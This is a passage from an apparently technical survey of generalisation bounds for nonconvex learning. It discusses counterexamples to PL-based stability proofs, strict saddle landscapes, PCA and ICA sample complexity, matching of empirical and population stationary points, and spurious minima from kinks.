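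The first is the selection problem again. A lemma in the proof states that the gradient at the empirical minimiser is stable at order 1/n, but its argument wrongly assumes that PL makes the minimiser unique. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen give a counterexample with parameters x, a point in the plane, and θ, an angle. Each example z is 0 or 1, and the loss is half the squared distance from x to z times the unit vector at angle θ. Every angle has its own minimiser of the empirical risk, so an ERM rule may choose θ = 0 when the first example is 0 and θ = π when it is 1. Changing only the first example can then change the gradient on z = 1 by 2 − 1/n, while the lemma would allow a change of at most 100/n. The excess risk is unaffected by the choice of minimiser, because all the empirical minimisers have the same loss on every example. If z = 1 has probability 1/n, the expected excess risk is of order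 1/n^2.

The second fault does affect the excess risk. The parameters are now a number p between 0 and 1 and 2n numbers q_1, …, q_2n between −1 and 1. Each example is an index j drawn uniformly from the 2n possibilities, with loss

f = 1 − p + (1 − q_j)^2/4.

The best parameters, p = 1 and every q_j = 1, have zero population risk. The slope in p is −1 everywhere, so the squared gradient norm is at least 1. The risk never exceeds 2, so PL holds with μ = 1/4 for every sample and for the population. One ERM rule sets p = 1, q_j = 1 for each index in the sample and q_j = −1 for all others, which gives zero empirical risk. But n examples cover at most half of the 2n indices, and the loss on each of the others is 1. The population risk is therefore at least 1/2 for every sample, whereas the theorem's bound would tend to zero.

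PL holds here only because the minimum lies at the edge of p's range, where the gradient is not zero. The proof therefore cannot set the empirical gradient to zero at the minimiser. For constrained problems, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen use a version of PL that ignores any part of the gradient that would move the parameter outside the constraint set. In the example, the constant for this version is at most 1/(2n), which is too small for a useful bound.

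The refuted claim is thus the 2025 theorem for ERM on a constrained set under ordinary PL. The example does not settle the unconstrained case, where a proof would still have to justify the stability of the chosen minimisers. Neither example is strongly convex, so neither contradicts the 2024 theorems. Charles and Papailiopoulos also set the gradient to zero at the minimisers, so their PL results require minimisers where the gradient is actually zero.

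Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen have a 1/n^2 result of their own that does not use stability. For unconstrained parameters, they assume that the losses are nonnegative and β-smooth and that R_S satisfies PL with constant μ for almost every sample. Let V be the variance of the gradient ∇f(w_pop,z) and let G be a limit on its length. If n ≥ 4β/μ, then with probability at least 1 − δ every empirical minimiser has excess risk of at most

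14βV log(6/δ)/(μ^2 n) + 10βG^2 log^2(6/δ)/(μ^2 n^2).

The proof starts at w_pop, which does not depend on the sample. The population gradient is zero there, so the empirical gradient is only sampling noise, with norm of order √(V/n) + G/n. PL then guarantees an empirical minimiser within 1/μ times that norm of w_pop. By smoothness, the excess risk of this minimiser is at most β/2 times its squared distance from w_pop. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen extend the bound to the other minimisers by showing that all empirical minimisers have nearly the same population risk. They do this by replacing one example at a time and comparing values of the risk, much as in the deletion argument above.

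With β = μ = G = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.009 if V = 1 and 0.000005 if V = 0.0001. For a fixed distribution with any gradient noise at w_pop, the 1/n term dominates once n is large enough. The bound shrinks as 1/n^2 for all n only if V = 0, meaning w_pop is a stationary point of the loss on almost every example.

The result also covers gradient descent. After T steps of size 1/β, the two terms double and a third appears, equal to (2β/μ)(1 − μ/β)^T times the initial optimisation error. If β/μ = 100 and the initial error is 1, about 2,400 steps reduce the third term to 1/n^2 at n = 10,000.

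The assumption remains strong. PL for almost every sample implies PL for the loss on almost every individual example, since a sample might consist of n nearly identical examples. The PL constant μ also must not shrink as the sample grows. In the example with 2n indices, removing p and letting the q_j range freely makes the minimisers stationary, but μ is then 1/(2n) and β is 1/2. The condition n ≥ 4β/μ becomes n ≥ 4n, so the theorem does not apply.

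### Two basins in a small network

Charles and Papailiopoulos prove PL for some simple networks, mostly linear ones, but they also construct a small network for which it fails. The network has one weight w, computes (wx)^2 + wx from input x, and has a squared-error loss. About half of the training examples have input −1 and the rest have input −1/2, all with target 1. The average loss has a minimum of 0.16 at w ≈ −0.70 and another of 0.65 at w ≈ 1.69, with a local maximum between them at w ≈ 0.598. PL fails because the gradient is zero at the local maximum, where the loss is above its global minimum.

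One more example completes the sample. Its target is 0, and its input places the hump of its own loss slightly to the right of 0.598 in S and slightly to the left in S'. If gradient descent starts at 0.598, the slopes of the other examples cancel and this one example decides the direction. Gradient descent then goes to the left-hand minimum on S and to the right-hand one on S'. On an example with input −1/2 and target 1, the losses of the two models are about 0.28 and 1.28. The difference does not shrink as n grows, so gradient descent is not uniformly stable. (The theorem allows any step size up to 1, but the curvature at the left-hand minimum is about 6.6, so gradient descent settles there only with steps below about 0.3.)

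This instability requires a carefully chosen starting point. One example has weight 1/n in the empirical risk, so the two runs separate only if they start in an interval whose width is of order 1/n. If we drew the starting point at random from a wide interval, the runs would separate with probability of order 1/n, and gradient descent would be stable at order 1/n for these two samples, on average over the starting point.

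SGD with a first step of size 1 is stable to order 1/n even when it starts at the hump. At w = 0.598, the slope is −0.49 for an example with input −1 and 0.49 for one with input −1/2. With probability 1 − 1/n, the first step uses an example that S and S' share, and both runs move to the same point, about 1.08 if the input is −1 or 0.11 if it is −1/2. From there, both kinds of shared example move the runs in the same direction, so the runs enter the same basin and end within order 1/n of each other. With probability 1/n, the first step uses the example that differs, and the runs may separate. The expected difference in loss is therefore of order 1/n.

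Charles and Papailiopoulos state the result for a constant step size of 1, but the later steps must be smaller. With that step size, three draws in a row with input −1 would take w from 0.60 to 1.08, then to 3.21, then to about −63. Their argument works if the step size falls after the first step.

They see the example as a further indication that SGD can generalise better than gradient descent on the full sample. But SGD's first draw determines which basin a run ends in, and about half of runs end at the right-hand minimum, where the empirical risk is 0.50 higher than at the left-hand one. The expected optimisation error is therefore about 0.25 for any large n.

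The example shows which part of the PL proof fails when the minima are only local. If R_S curves upwards around a minimum, changing one training example still moves that minimum only by a distance of order 1/n, but the curvature there does not determine which basin a run enters.

In their conclusion, Charles and Papailiopoulos list as open the problem of proving stability for any algorithm that converges to approximate local minima of a general nonconvex loss. They also ask which local minimum has the smallest generalisation gap and whether the geometry around it could identify it. They note that the minimum that generalises best may not be a global one.

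## Strict saddle problems and the example of principal component analysis

For algorithms that reach only local minima, stability is easier to prove when all local minima are equally good. This is true of principal component analysis, which finds the direction that captures the most variation in a dataset. Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz prove 1/n bounds for such problems. They argue that removing one training example leaves the minimiser inside a region where the empirical risk is strongly convex, so the stability argument for strongly convex losses still works.

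### From strict saddle to strong convexity

Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz call a function (α, γ, τ)-strict saddle if it has no spurious local minimum and every point meets at least one of three conditions: the gradient there has norm at least τ, the Hessian there has an eigenvalue of −γ or less, or the point is within distance r of a local minimum around which the function is α-strongly convex out to distance 2r.

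Ge and colleagues fix r in advance, but here r can differ from point to point and does not appear in the bound. To match the earlier sections, we write λ for α and L for the Lipschitz constant, which Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz call ρ. The losses are also β-smooth.

Suppose the empirical risk R_S is strict saddle and the parameters are unconstrained. Let v minimise R_S, and let u minimise the empirical risk R_−i on the sample without z_i. The proof locates u in three steps.

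1. The gradients of the other n − 1 losses sum to zero at u, so ∇R_S(u) = ∇f(u,z_i)/n. Its norm is at most L/n, which is below τ once n > L/τ.
2. The Hessians of the other losses sum to a matrix with no negative eigenvalue, because u is a minimum of R_−i. Adding z_i can lower an eigenvalue of the average by at most β/n, which is less than γ once n > β/γ.
3. Only the third condition remains, so u lies in a λ-strongly convex region around a local minimum w' of R_S. This minimum is global, because R_S has no spurious ones.

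The rest follows the strongly convex proof. Since u minimises the risk without z_i, moving from w' to u can raise R_S only through the loss on z_i. Hence

(λ/2)‖u − w'‖^2 ≤ R_S(u) − R_S(w') ≤ (1/n)[f(u,z_i) − f(w',z_i)] ≤ (L/n)‖u − w'‖.

So u is within 2L/(λn) of w', and their losses on z_i differ by at most 2L^2/(λn), or 2ρ^2/(αn) in the original notation. This is the same bound as for strongly convex losses, and it does not contain d.

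However, stability concerns v, which may be a different global minimum from w'. Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz treat the two as equal because they have the same empirical risk, but two minima with the same average loss can have different losses on z_i. For example, consider the two-basin loss (w^2 − 1)^2/4 − zw and a sample with equally many values 1 and −1. Then R_S has two global minima, at −1 and 1, and no spurious local minima. Suppose ERM returns v = 1. If we delete an example with z_i = 1, the remaining sample has more −1s than 1s, so u is close to −1. The loss on z_i is then about 1 at u and −1 at v. If we instead delete an example with z_i = −1, the minimiser stays near 1. Averaged over i, the loss on z_i therefore changes by about 1, however large n is.

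The step is valid if all global minima have the same loss on every example, as they do in PCA. It is unnecessary if R_−i is strict saddle with the same constants. This second condition fails in the two-basin example because R_−i has a spurious minimum. The deletion argument from the previous section then gives a bound of L^2/(λ(n − 1)), whichever minimisers ERM picks, and this bounds the expected excess risk as before. If the strict saddle property fails with probability δ and losses lie between 0 and M, the failures add a term of order Mδ, so a 1/n rate requires δ to be of order 1/n.

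Since every local minimum is global here, any algorithm that converges to a local minimum minimizes the empirical risk. Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz point out that SGD can therefore run for arbitrarily long without losing stability, whereas Hardt and colleagues' stability bound for general nonconvex losses grows with the number of steps.

### When only the population risk is strict saddle

Often we can analyse the population risk but not the empirical risk of a particular sample. For a strict saddle population risk on a bounded parameter set, Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz prove that ERM reaches an excess risk of ε with a sample size of order

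d(L^2/τ^2 + β^2/γ^2 + L^2/(λε)),

up to logarithms. (They write L/τ^2, β/γ^2 and β/(λε), but the required sample size would then depend on the units of the loss.) For large n, this means an excess risk of order d/n.

The factor d comes from covering the parameter set with small balls, as in the √(d/n) baseline, but the argument here bounds gradients instead of losses. A set of radius B needs about (4B/r)^d balls of radius r, so log(1/δ) in the sample size becomes log(1/δ) + d log(4B/r). With B = 1, r = 0.01 and d = 100, the second term is about 600, while log(1/δ) is less than 5 at 99% confidence.

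The same argument for Hessians ensures that no saddle point of the population risk becomes a local minimum of the empirical risk. The local minima of the empirical risk therefore lie in the strongly convex regions, where a point with excess risk ε has a population gradient of norm at least √(2λε). The sampling error of the gradient is of order L√(d/n), so the empirical gradient can vanish at such a point only if √(2λε) is at most of that order. Squaring gives an excess risk of order at most L^2d/(λn).

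The two theorems also require different sample sizes. With L = β = λ = 1, τ = γ = 0.01 and d = 1,000, just over 100 examples are enough if the empirical risk is strict saddle, because deleting one example changes the gradient by only 1/n. If we know only that the population risk is strict saddle, the sampling error √(d/n) must fall below 0.01, which takes about 10 million examples. The dimension-free theorem avoids this requirement by assuming that the empirical risk is strict saddle. If the only way to prove that assumption is to cover the parameter set, the required sample size again includes a factor of d.

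Foster, Sekhari and Sridharan (2018), in *Uniform Convergence of Gradients for Non-Convex Learning and Optimization*, use the same covering argument to obtain a gradient-estimation error of √(d/n), but improve it to order 1/√n for generalised linear models, which apply a fixed curve such as the logistic function to a linear function of the input. For bounded inputs x and parameters, and under assumptions on the curve and the labels, they prove an excess-risk bound of order 1/(κn) at stationary points of the empirical risk, where κ is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of E[xx^T]. This bound can still depend on the dimension through κ. If the inputs have length at most 1 and span all d dimensions, the d eigenvalues sum to at most 1, so κ is at most 1/d and the bound is at least of order d/n. They also prove a bound of order 1/√n that does not involve κ.

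### What the theorem promises for spurious minima

Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz remark that the proof of their d/n theorem also applies beyond ERM. If the population risk has spurious minima but meets the rest of the strict saddle definition, then with the same sample size, the population risk at every local minimum of R_S is within ε of its value at some local minimum of the population risk. This guarantee does not require stability, so it holds even if a small change in the sample leads the algorithm to a different basin.

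However, this population minimum need not be the best one. In the two-basin example, suppose z has mean 0.1 and variance 1, and n = 10,000. If training ends in the left-hand basin, the expected population risk is only about 0.00003 above its value at −0.946. But −0.946 has an excess risk of about 0.20, which the remark does not cover. Yi and colleagues instead object that the d/n rate is uninformative when d is of the same order as n.

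The guarantee for local minima can fail if the loss has kinks. *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization* (Wang, Díaz and Jiang, 2026) gives an example with empirical risk −t^2 + a|t|, where a is the average of n standard normal variables. The population risk is −t^2, which has a maximum at zero. With probability 1/2, a is positive and the empirical risk has a local minimum at zero, because a|t| exceeds t^2 for small nonzero t. This minimum tends to get shallower as n grows, but its probability stays at 1/2.

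They prove that the same thing happens in robust phase retrieval, where the task is to recover a vector, up to its sign, from the squares of random linear measurements. The population risk has no spurious minima, but in any fixed dimension of at least 4, the empirical risk has one with probability above 0.136 for all large n. Their proof uses spurious minima that approach saddle points of the population risk where the excess risk is at least 0.69. ERM still recovers the vector in this noiseless problem, but an algorithm guaranteed to reach only a local minimum might not.

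### Principal component analysis

PCA is a case where we can check the shape of the empirical risk without covering the parameter set. Let z be a random vector of length at most 1, and approximate it by its projection onto a unit vector w. The population risk is

R(w) = ½E‖z − (w·z)w‖^2 = ½E‖z‖^2 − ½w^T Q w,

where Q = E[zz^T]. Let q_1 ≥ q_2 ≥ … be the eigenvalues of Q, with eigenvectors e_1, e_2, …, and let G = q_1 − q_2 be the gap between the two largest. If G is positive, the only minimisers are e_1 and −e_1, so K = 2. They give the same projection and hence the same loss on every example.

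Rotating w by an angle θ from e_1 towards another eigenvector e_j gives an excess risk of ½(q_1 − q_j) sin^2 θ. At θ = 0 the curvature is q_1 − q_j, which is at least the gap G. At θ = 90 degrees, where w = e_j, the curvature is −(q_1 − q_j), which is at most −G. A larger gap therefore makes the minima more strongly curved and the saddle points easier to leave. If G = 0, rotating from e_1 to e_2 leaves the risk unchanged, so the minima are degenerate.

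Since w must have length 1, Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz use a version of the definition that considers only directions along the sphere. They prove that the empirical risk satisfies this version with λ, γ and τ all proportional to the gap of the sample matrix Q_S, the average of z_i z_i^T. If the gradient at w is small, w is concentrated on eigenvectors of Q_S whose eigenvalues are close to w^T Q_S w. Then either w is near the leading eigenvector or its negative, or the risk curves downwards from w towards them.

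It remains to show that the sample preserves the gap. If Q_S is within G/4 of Q, no eigenvalue moves by more than G/4, so a gap of at least G/2 survives. This takes of order log(d)/G^2 examples, and the dimension enters only through the logarithm. The excess risk is then of order 1/(nG), and the sample size for a target ε is of order

1/G^2 + 1/(εG),

up to logarithms. Without a gap assumption, the sample size is of order 1/ε^2, and Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz cite a matching lower bound.

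For G = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, preserving the gap takes 100 examples and reaching the target takes 1,000, for a total of 1,100, compared with 10,000 without the gap assumption. The table shows how this depends on G and ε.

| Gap G | Target ε | 1/G^2 | 1/(εG) | Sum | Without a gap assumption, 1/ε^2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 10,000 |
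| 0.1 | 0.001 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,100 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |

The gap G helps only when ε is well below it. If ε is above G/2, even e_2 meets the target excess risk. A small excess risk also does not guarantee a direction close to e_1. For example, when G = 0.1, a vector 26 degrees from e_1 towards e_2 has an excess risk just below 0.01.

The estimate of Q_S already gives a generalisation bound, but this route requires estimating Q to accuracy ε, which takes on the order of 1/ε^2 samples. Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz anticipate the objection that this bound makes their strict saddle argument redundant. Their argument requires accuracy only of order G, because it then uses curvature to bound the excess risk.

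El Hanchi, Erdogdu and Maddison (2025), in *A Geometric Analysis of PCA*, find the exact large-sample distribution of the excess risk. For a single direction, n times the excess risk has a limiting distribution with mean

½ Σ_{j≥2} E[(e_1·z)^2(e_j·z)^2]/(q_1 − q_j).

For vectors of length at most 1, this is at most 1/(8G), which confirms the order 1/(nG). Suppose z has coordinates ±√0.55 and ±√0.45 with independent random signs. Then G = 0.1, and at n = 10,000 the expected excess risk is about 0.00012. Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz's explicit bound of 4/(nG) gives 0.004, which is about 32 times larger.

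El Hanchi and colleagues also treat PCA with k directions, where the relevant gap is q_k − q_{k+1}. When k is 2 or more, rotating the k vectors within the subspace they span does not change the projection, so the minima in terms of these vectors are degenerate even if the gap is positive. El Hanchi and colleagues therefore use the whole subspace as the parameter. If the gap is zero, the best subspace is not unique, and their method does not apply.

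### Independent component analysis

Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz apply their d/n theorem to independent component analysis (ICA), which separates mixed signals into independent sources. In their version, x has d independent coordinates, each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and we observe y = Ax for an unknown orthonormal matrix A. Minimising E(w·y)^4 over unit vectors w recovers a column of A up to sign. This objective has 2d local minima, all equally good.

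The stated sample size for recovering all columns is of order d^(5/2)/ε plus a polynomial in d, up to logarithms. The exponent 5/2 is doubtful because the calculation uses a bound of order √d on the derivatives of the expected objective, but the theorem requires a bound for every example, where the gradient can be of order d^2. The polynomial is also enormous, since the proof takes τ = 4(10d)^(−8), which makes 1/τ^2 about 6 × 10^30 even for d = 10.

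Later work gives much smaller sample sizes. Auddy and Yuan (2023), in *Large Dimensional Independent Component Analysis*, prove that estimating the columns to within a small angle φ takes of order d/φ^2 examples with unlimited computation. Excess risk near a minimum is proportional to φ^2, so reaching excess risk ε takes of order d/ε examples. They also prove that low-degree polynomial algorithms, a broad class of efficient methods, need at least about d^2 examples. Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, study data with one hidden non-Gaussian direction. They prove that FastICA, the most popular ICA algorithm, needs about d^4 examples to find this direction from a random start, while SGD on a suitably smoothed loss needs only about d^2, which for d = 100 is 10,000 examples instead of 100 million.

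## When the empirical risk has the same local minima as the population risk

To prove their d/n rate, Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz showed that every local minimum of R_S lies close to a local minimum of R. In *The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses*, Mei, Bai and Montanari (2017) proved the stronger result that, for large enough n, the stationary points of the two risks correspond one to one, with minima matched to minima and saddle points to saddle points. The theorem allows spurious minima, so if R has K local minima, an algorithm that reaches a local minimum of R_S ends near one of those K points, and its excess risk depends mainly on which one.

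### Uniform convergence of gradients and Hessians

Mei and colleagues keep the parameters in a ball of radius r. They assume that the gradient of the loss on a random example has Gaussian-like tails of scale σ in every direction, that the Hessian has exponential tails of scale σ^2, and that the Hessian changes gradually with w. If n is at least of order d log d, then with high probability every w in the ball satisfies

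‖∇R_S(w) − ∇R(w)‖ ≤ σ√(Cd log n/n)

and the Hessians of R_S and R differ by at most σ^2√(Cd log n/n) in any direction. The factor C grows only logarithmically with r and with the inverse of the failure probability.

As in the √(d/n) baseline, the proof covers the ball with a grid, here of about (3r/ε)^d points, where ε is the largest distance from any w to the grid. At one grid point, the gradient error is a vector, and its length is at most twice its largest component along 6^d fixed directions. Each component is an average of n independent terms, so it exceeds h with probability at most exp(−nh^2/(2σ^2)). Adding these probabilities over all grid points and directions gives at most

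(18r/ε)^d exp(−nh^2/(2σ^2)),

which becomes small once h exceeds σ√(2d log(18r/ε)/n). Between grid points, the gradients change by at most ε times the largest curvature. Choosing ε of order 1/(nd) makes this change negligible, and since ε appears only inside a logarithm, such a fine grid costs just the factor log n. The same steps work for the Hessians.

For n = 10,000, d = 100 and r = 1, with ε = 1/(nd), the bound on the gradient error is about 1.2σ. The error at a single fixed w is typically √(d/n)σ, or 0.1σ, but the bound is larger because it has to hold for every w at once.

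### Matching the stationary points

The matching theorem needs a population risk with no ambiguous points. Mei and colleagues call R strongly Morse if its gradient is longer than some τ on the boundary of the ball and if, wherever the gradient inside is at most τ, every eigenvalue of the Hessian is at least λ in absolute value. The strict saddle property restricts only the lowest eigenvalue at a saddle point, while this condition restricts all of them. The required sample size is

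n ≥ 4Cd log n × max(σ^2/τ^2, σ^4/λ^2),

which brings the gradients within τ/2 of each other and the Hessians within λ/2.

One way to see why the points then match is to slide gradually from R to R_S through the mixtures (1 − s)R + sR_S, with s going from 0 to 1. At any stationary point of a mixture, the gradient of R is at most τ/2, so every eigenvalue of the mixture's Hessian is still at least λ/2 in absolute value. Stationary points can appear, vanish or merge only where some eigenvalue is zero, and they cannot cross the boundary, where the gradient stays above τ/2. Each one therefore moves along its own path and keeps the same number of downward directions. Its speed is at most the gradient error divided by λ/2, so it ends within

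(2σ/λ)√(Cd log n/n)

of where it started. Mei and colleagues state the same distance, with an extra condition on third derivatives that this argument does not need.

If the curvature of R is at most β, the population risk at distance D from a local minimum is at most βD^2/2 higher than at the minimum. The population risk at each local minimum of R_S is therefore higher than at the corresponding local minimum of R by at most order d log n/n, which is close to the d/n rate of the previous section. When R has no spurious minima, this bounds the excess risk.

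The theorem can require a large sample even for moderate thresholds. With σ = C = 1, τ = λ = 0.1 and d = 1,000, it requires about 6 million examples, although d log d is only about 7,000.

In the two-basin example, R_S has two minima with a hump between them whenever the sample mean m lies between −0.385 and 0.385. Above 0.385, the left-hand minimum merges with the hump and disappears. If z is normal with mean 0.1 and variance 1, then at n = 100 the stationary points match in about 99.8% of samples. But m is negative in 16% of samples, and the left-hand minimum is then lower on the training data. So even when the stationary points match, the order of the minima can change if their depths are close.

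### An application to robust regression

Robust regression fits a linear model y = w_0·x + noise while limiting the influence of outliers. One standard choice is Tukey's loss. For a residual t = y − w·x, it equals 1 − (1 − t^2/t_0^2)^3 when |t| is at most t_0, and 1 beyond that. The loss on any outlier is therefore at most 1, but this cap makes the loss nonconvex.

Let ψ be the slope of the loss as a function of the residual. Mei and colleagues assume that:

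- ψ is odd, nonnegative for positive residuals, and bounded together with its first two derivatives
- the noise is symmetric, and g(u) = E ψ(u + noise) is positive for all u > 0, with g'(0) > 0
- the inputs x have mean zero and Gaussian-like tails, and vary in every direction
- the true w_0 has length at most r/3.

(Tukey's loss narrowly misses the first condition, because the second derivative of ψ jumps at t_0. The covering argument needs only a Hessian that changes gradually, which Tukey's loss has.)

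Under these conditions, the population risk R has a single stationary point, w_0. If u = x·(w − w_0) is the difference between the predictions of w and w_0, then the slope of R at w in the direction w − w_0 is E[u g(u)]. Since g is odd and positive for positive u, the slope is positive for every w other than w_0. The Hessian at w_0 is g'(0)E[xx^T], which has only positive eigenvalues.

The noise condition excludes some distributions. Suppose the noise is 3 or −3 with equal probability, and t_0 = 4.685, the value Mei and colleagues use in their experiments. Tukey's loss curves downwards at residuals of ±3, so w_0 is a local maximum of the population risk. A noise density that is positive everywhere and decreases with distance from zero avoids this problem.

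Under the conditions above, R_S has a unique local minimum in the ball with high probability when n is of order d log d. Gradient descent converges to this minimum exponentially fast from any start within 2r/3 of w_0, and the minimum lies within order √(d log n/n) of w_0. For w_0 with only s nonzero coordinates, Mei and colleagues add an ℓ1 penalty and prove, under further conditions, that the minimum is unique when n is of order s log^2 d, which can be far below d.

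### Flat directions

The strongly Morse condition fails in many symmetric problems. In phase retrieval with a squared loss, the population risk has a sphere of saddle points perpendicular to the hidden vector. The risk curves downwards towards the hidden vector but is flat along the sphere, so the Hessian has zero eigenvalues there. Li, Tang and Wakin (2019), in *The Landscape of Non-convex Empirical Risk with Degenerate Population Risk*, replace the condition on all eigenvalues with one on the lowest, which must be either at least λ or at most −λ wherever the gradient of R has norm at most τ. Yi and colleagues use a condition of this kind to rule out extra minima.

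Li and colleagues again assume that the gradients of R_S and R differ by at most τ/2 and their Hessians by at most λ/2. They prove that each connected piece of the small-gradient region contains at most one local minimum of R, and that R_S has the same number of local minima there as R. In a piece with strict saddle points of R, any saddle points of R_S are also strict. The number of saddle points may change, since sampling noise can break the sphere into separate saddle points, but an algorithm that escapes strict saddles can escape all of them.

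The empirical risk can still have a local minimum that the population risk lacks if the population risk has a stationary point where the Hessian's lowest eigenvalue is zero. For example, if the loss is w^3 − zw and z is distributed symmetrically around zero, the population risk is w^3, which has no local minimum. But the empirical risk R_S has one at √(m/3) whenever the sample mean m is positive, which happens in about half of all samples, however large n is.

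Degenerate minima also violate the weaker condition. Matrix sensing aims to recover a low-rank matrix from random linear measurements, usually by writing it as UU^T. As in PCA with several directions, rotating the columns of U doesn't change this product, so the minima are degenerate. Li and colleagues treat all rotations of U as one point, which removes the flat directions. This works because rotation leaves the empirical risk exactly unchanged for every sample, but it also requires U to have full column rank.

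### Losses with kinks

Kinks can create spurious minima even where the population risk curves clearly downwards. In the earlier example of Wang and colleagues, the empirical risk is R_S(t) = −t^2 + a|t|, where a is random and of order 1/√n. When a is positive, R_S rises on both sides of zero until |t| = a/2, where it is a^2/4 higher than at zero. For a = 0.01, a typical size at n = 10,000, this basin is 0.01 wide and 0.000025 deep.

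Away from zero, the two gradients differ by |a|, which shrinks as n grows, and the second derivatives are equal. The proof fails at the kink, where the slope of R_S jumps by 2a and no Hessian exists. With the kink, the probability of a spurious minimum is 1/2 at every n. If we replace |t| with the smooth function √(t^2 + h^2), the curvature of R_S at zero is a/h − 2, so a spurious minimum requires a > 2h. With h = 0.05, the probability of this is about 16% at n = 100 and below 10^(−22) at n = 10,000.

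In robust phase retrieval, spurious minima can even become more numerous as the sample grows. For each fixed dimension of at least 4, Wang and colleagues prove that their expected number grows at least like n^(d/2−1), which is n^4 for d = 10. Three factors produce this rate:

1. Each minimum that they count lies where the losses of d examples have kinks at once, and there are about n^d ways to choose d examples.
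2. The proof counts only points within about 1/√n of the population saddle points, which keeps a fraction of order 1/n of the candidates.
3. At such a point, the slopes of the remaining examples have a sum of order √n in each of d directions. The kinks can hold the point in place only if this sum is of order 1 in every direction, which has probability of order n^(−d/2).

The expected number of minima could be large just because a few rare samples have very many. Wang and colleagues rule this out by also bounding the expected square of the number of minima, which gives a lower bound of 0.136 on the probability of a spurious minimum. The true probability seems to be higher, since at every sample size from 12 to 64, more than half of their random problems in four dimensions had a spurious minimum.

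These minima did not often trap the algorithm tested. In 100 dimensions, a subgradient method with random perturbations started near the saddle points, and its success rate rose sharply once n/d reached about 4. The theorem does not cover this experiment directly, because it holds d fixed and does not specify how large n must be. But the experiment suggests that an algorithm can succeed more often than the number of bad minima would imply.

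### When n is proportional to d

Uniform convergence does not help when n is a fixed multiple of d, because an error of order √(d/n) does not shrink as n grows. Asgari, Montanari and Saeed (2026), in *Local minima of the empirical risk in high dimension*, instead count the local minima with a given property, such as a high estimation error. If the expected number tends to zero, then by Markov's inequality so does the probability that a sample has any such minimum.

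The count uses the Kac–Rice formula. For a region B of the parameter set,

E[number of stationary points of R_S in B] = ∫_B E[|det ∇^2R_S(w)| given ∇R_S(w) = 0] p_w(0) dw,

where p_w is the probability density of the random vector ∇R_S(w). To count only minima, one includes only Hessians with no negative eigenvalue. The formula is easiest to use when the gradient is Gaussian. The gradient of an empirical risk generally isn't, even with Gaussian inputs, so Asgari and colleagues apply the formula to a larger Gaussian process whose zeros correspond to the stationary points.

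The theorem covers Gaussian inputs and smooth losses that depend on x through a fixed number of linear functions, which includes two-layer networks with a fixed number of hidden neurons. It bounds the expected number of minima of each type by roughly exp(−nΦ), where Φ depends on the type. If Φ is zero for one type and positive for all others, then all well-behaved minima have the same limiting training error and the same limiting estimation error. Points too far from the origin and points where nearly every example has zero slope are among those that don't count as well-behaved.

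A negative Φ is much less informative. If a sample with e^(2n) bad minima occurs with probability e^(−n), the expected number is at least e^n, even though almost every sample may have none.

Asgari and colleagues work out the consequences for strictly convex losses, which have at most one minimum. Montanari and Saeed (2026), in *Topological trivialization in non-convex empirical risk minimization*, extend the results to nonconvex losses that depend on a single linear function of x. For robust regression, they prove that all well-behaved minima have the same limiting error once n/d exceeds a constant, if the equations for this error have a unique solution. This removes the factor of log d from the sample size that Mei and colleagues require. If the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variances, the population risk depends on w only through its distance from w_0, so a learner that reaches any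 of these minima has the same limiting excess risk as ERM.

The shared excess risk does not tend to zero, because n/d stays fixed. For example, in ordinary least squares with noise variance σ^2, the estimate's squared distance from w_0 tends to σ^2/(n/d − 1), which is about 0.11σ^2 at n = 10d.

The constant in the theorem can be large. Suppose the loss has curvature between −1 and 1, its average curvature stays above 0.5, and we consider minima within distance 1 of w_0 where the root mean square slope is above 0.5. Montanari and Saeed's condition then requires about 600 examples per parameter. They conjecture a much lower threshold for Tukey's loss. In simulations with d = 200, they ran gradient descent from 30 random starts on each dataset. The runs ended at the same minimum above the conjectured threshold and at very different points below it.

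In phase retrieval, gradient descent can succeed at values of n/d where spurious minima have not been ruled out. In *Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes*, Maillard, Bonnaire and Biroli (2026) use methods from theoretical physics, without a full proof, to derive a finite value of n/d above which a smooth loss has no spurious minima. Below that value, their bound allows exponentially many. But over much of this range, the typical points that the bound counts as minima have a downward direction towards the hidden vector. In simulations with d = 512, gradient descent from starts uncorrelated with the hidden vector began to succeed near the predicted n/d at which this direction appears.

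### Bounds on the gradient alone

If we know nothing about the landscape, we can still bound the population gradient at the trained parameters. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, split it in the same way as the excess risk:

E‖∇R(A(S))‖ ≤ E‖∇R_S(A(S))‖ + E‖∇R(A(S)) − ∇R_S(A(S))‖.

Optimisation theory bounds the first term on the right. The uniform bound of Mei and colleagues gives √(d log n/n) for the second, and Foster and colleagues removed the dependence on the dimension d for generalised linear models.

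Stability also gives dimension-free bounds for other smooth losses. An algorithm is ε-gradient-stable if replacing one training example changes the gradient of the loss on any example by at most ε in root mean square. According to Chen and colleagues, Lei proved in 2023 that the second term for such an algorithm is of order ε + 1/√n when the gradient noise has bounded variance. Chen and colleagues allow infinite variance, assuming only that the noise has a finite p-th moment for some p between 1 and 2, and their bound is of order ε + n^(−(p−1)/p). They apply it to versions of SGD that clip or normalise large gradients. At n = 10,000, ignoring constants, the term in n is 0.01 for p = 2, 0.046 for p = 1.5 and 0.43 for p = 1.1, compared with 0.96 for the uniform bound when d = 1,000.

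The excess risk can be large where the population gradient is small. At the left-hand minimum of the two-basin risk, the gradient is zero and the excess risk is 0.20. A point with a small gradient also need not be near a minimum. With Tukey's loss, almost every residual at a parameter far from w_0 lies beyond t_0, where the loss is flat, so the gradient is small. For standard normal inputs and noise and t_0 = 4.685, a point at distance 100 from w_0 has a gradient of norm about 0.00017 and an excess risk of about 0.86, on a loss that is at most 1.

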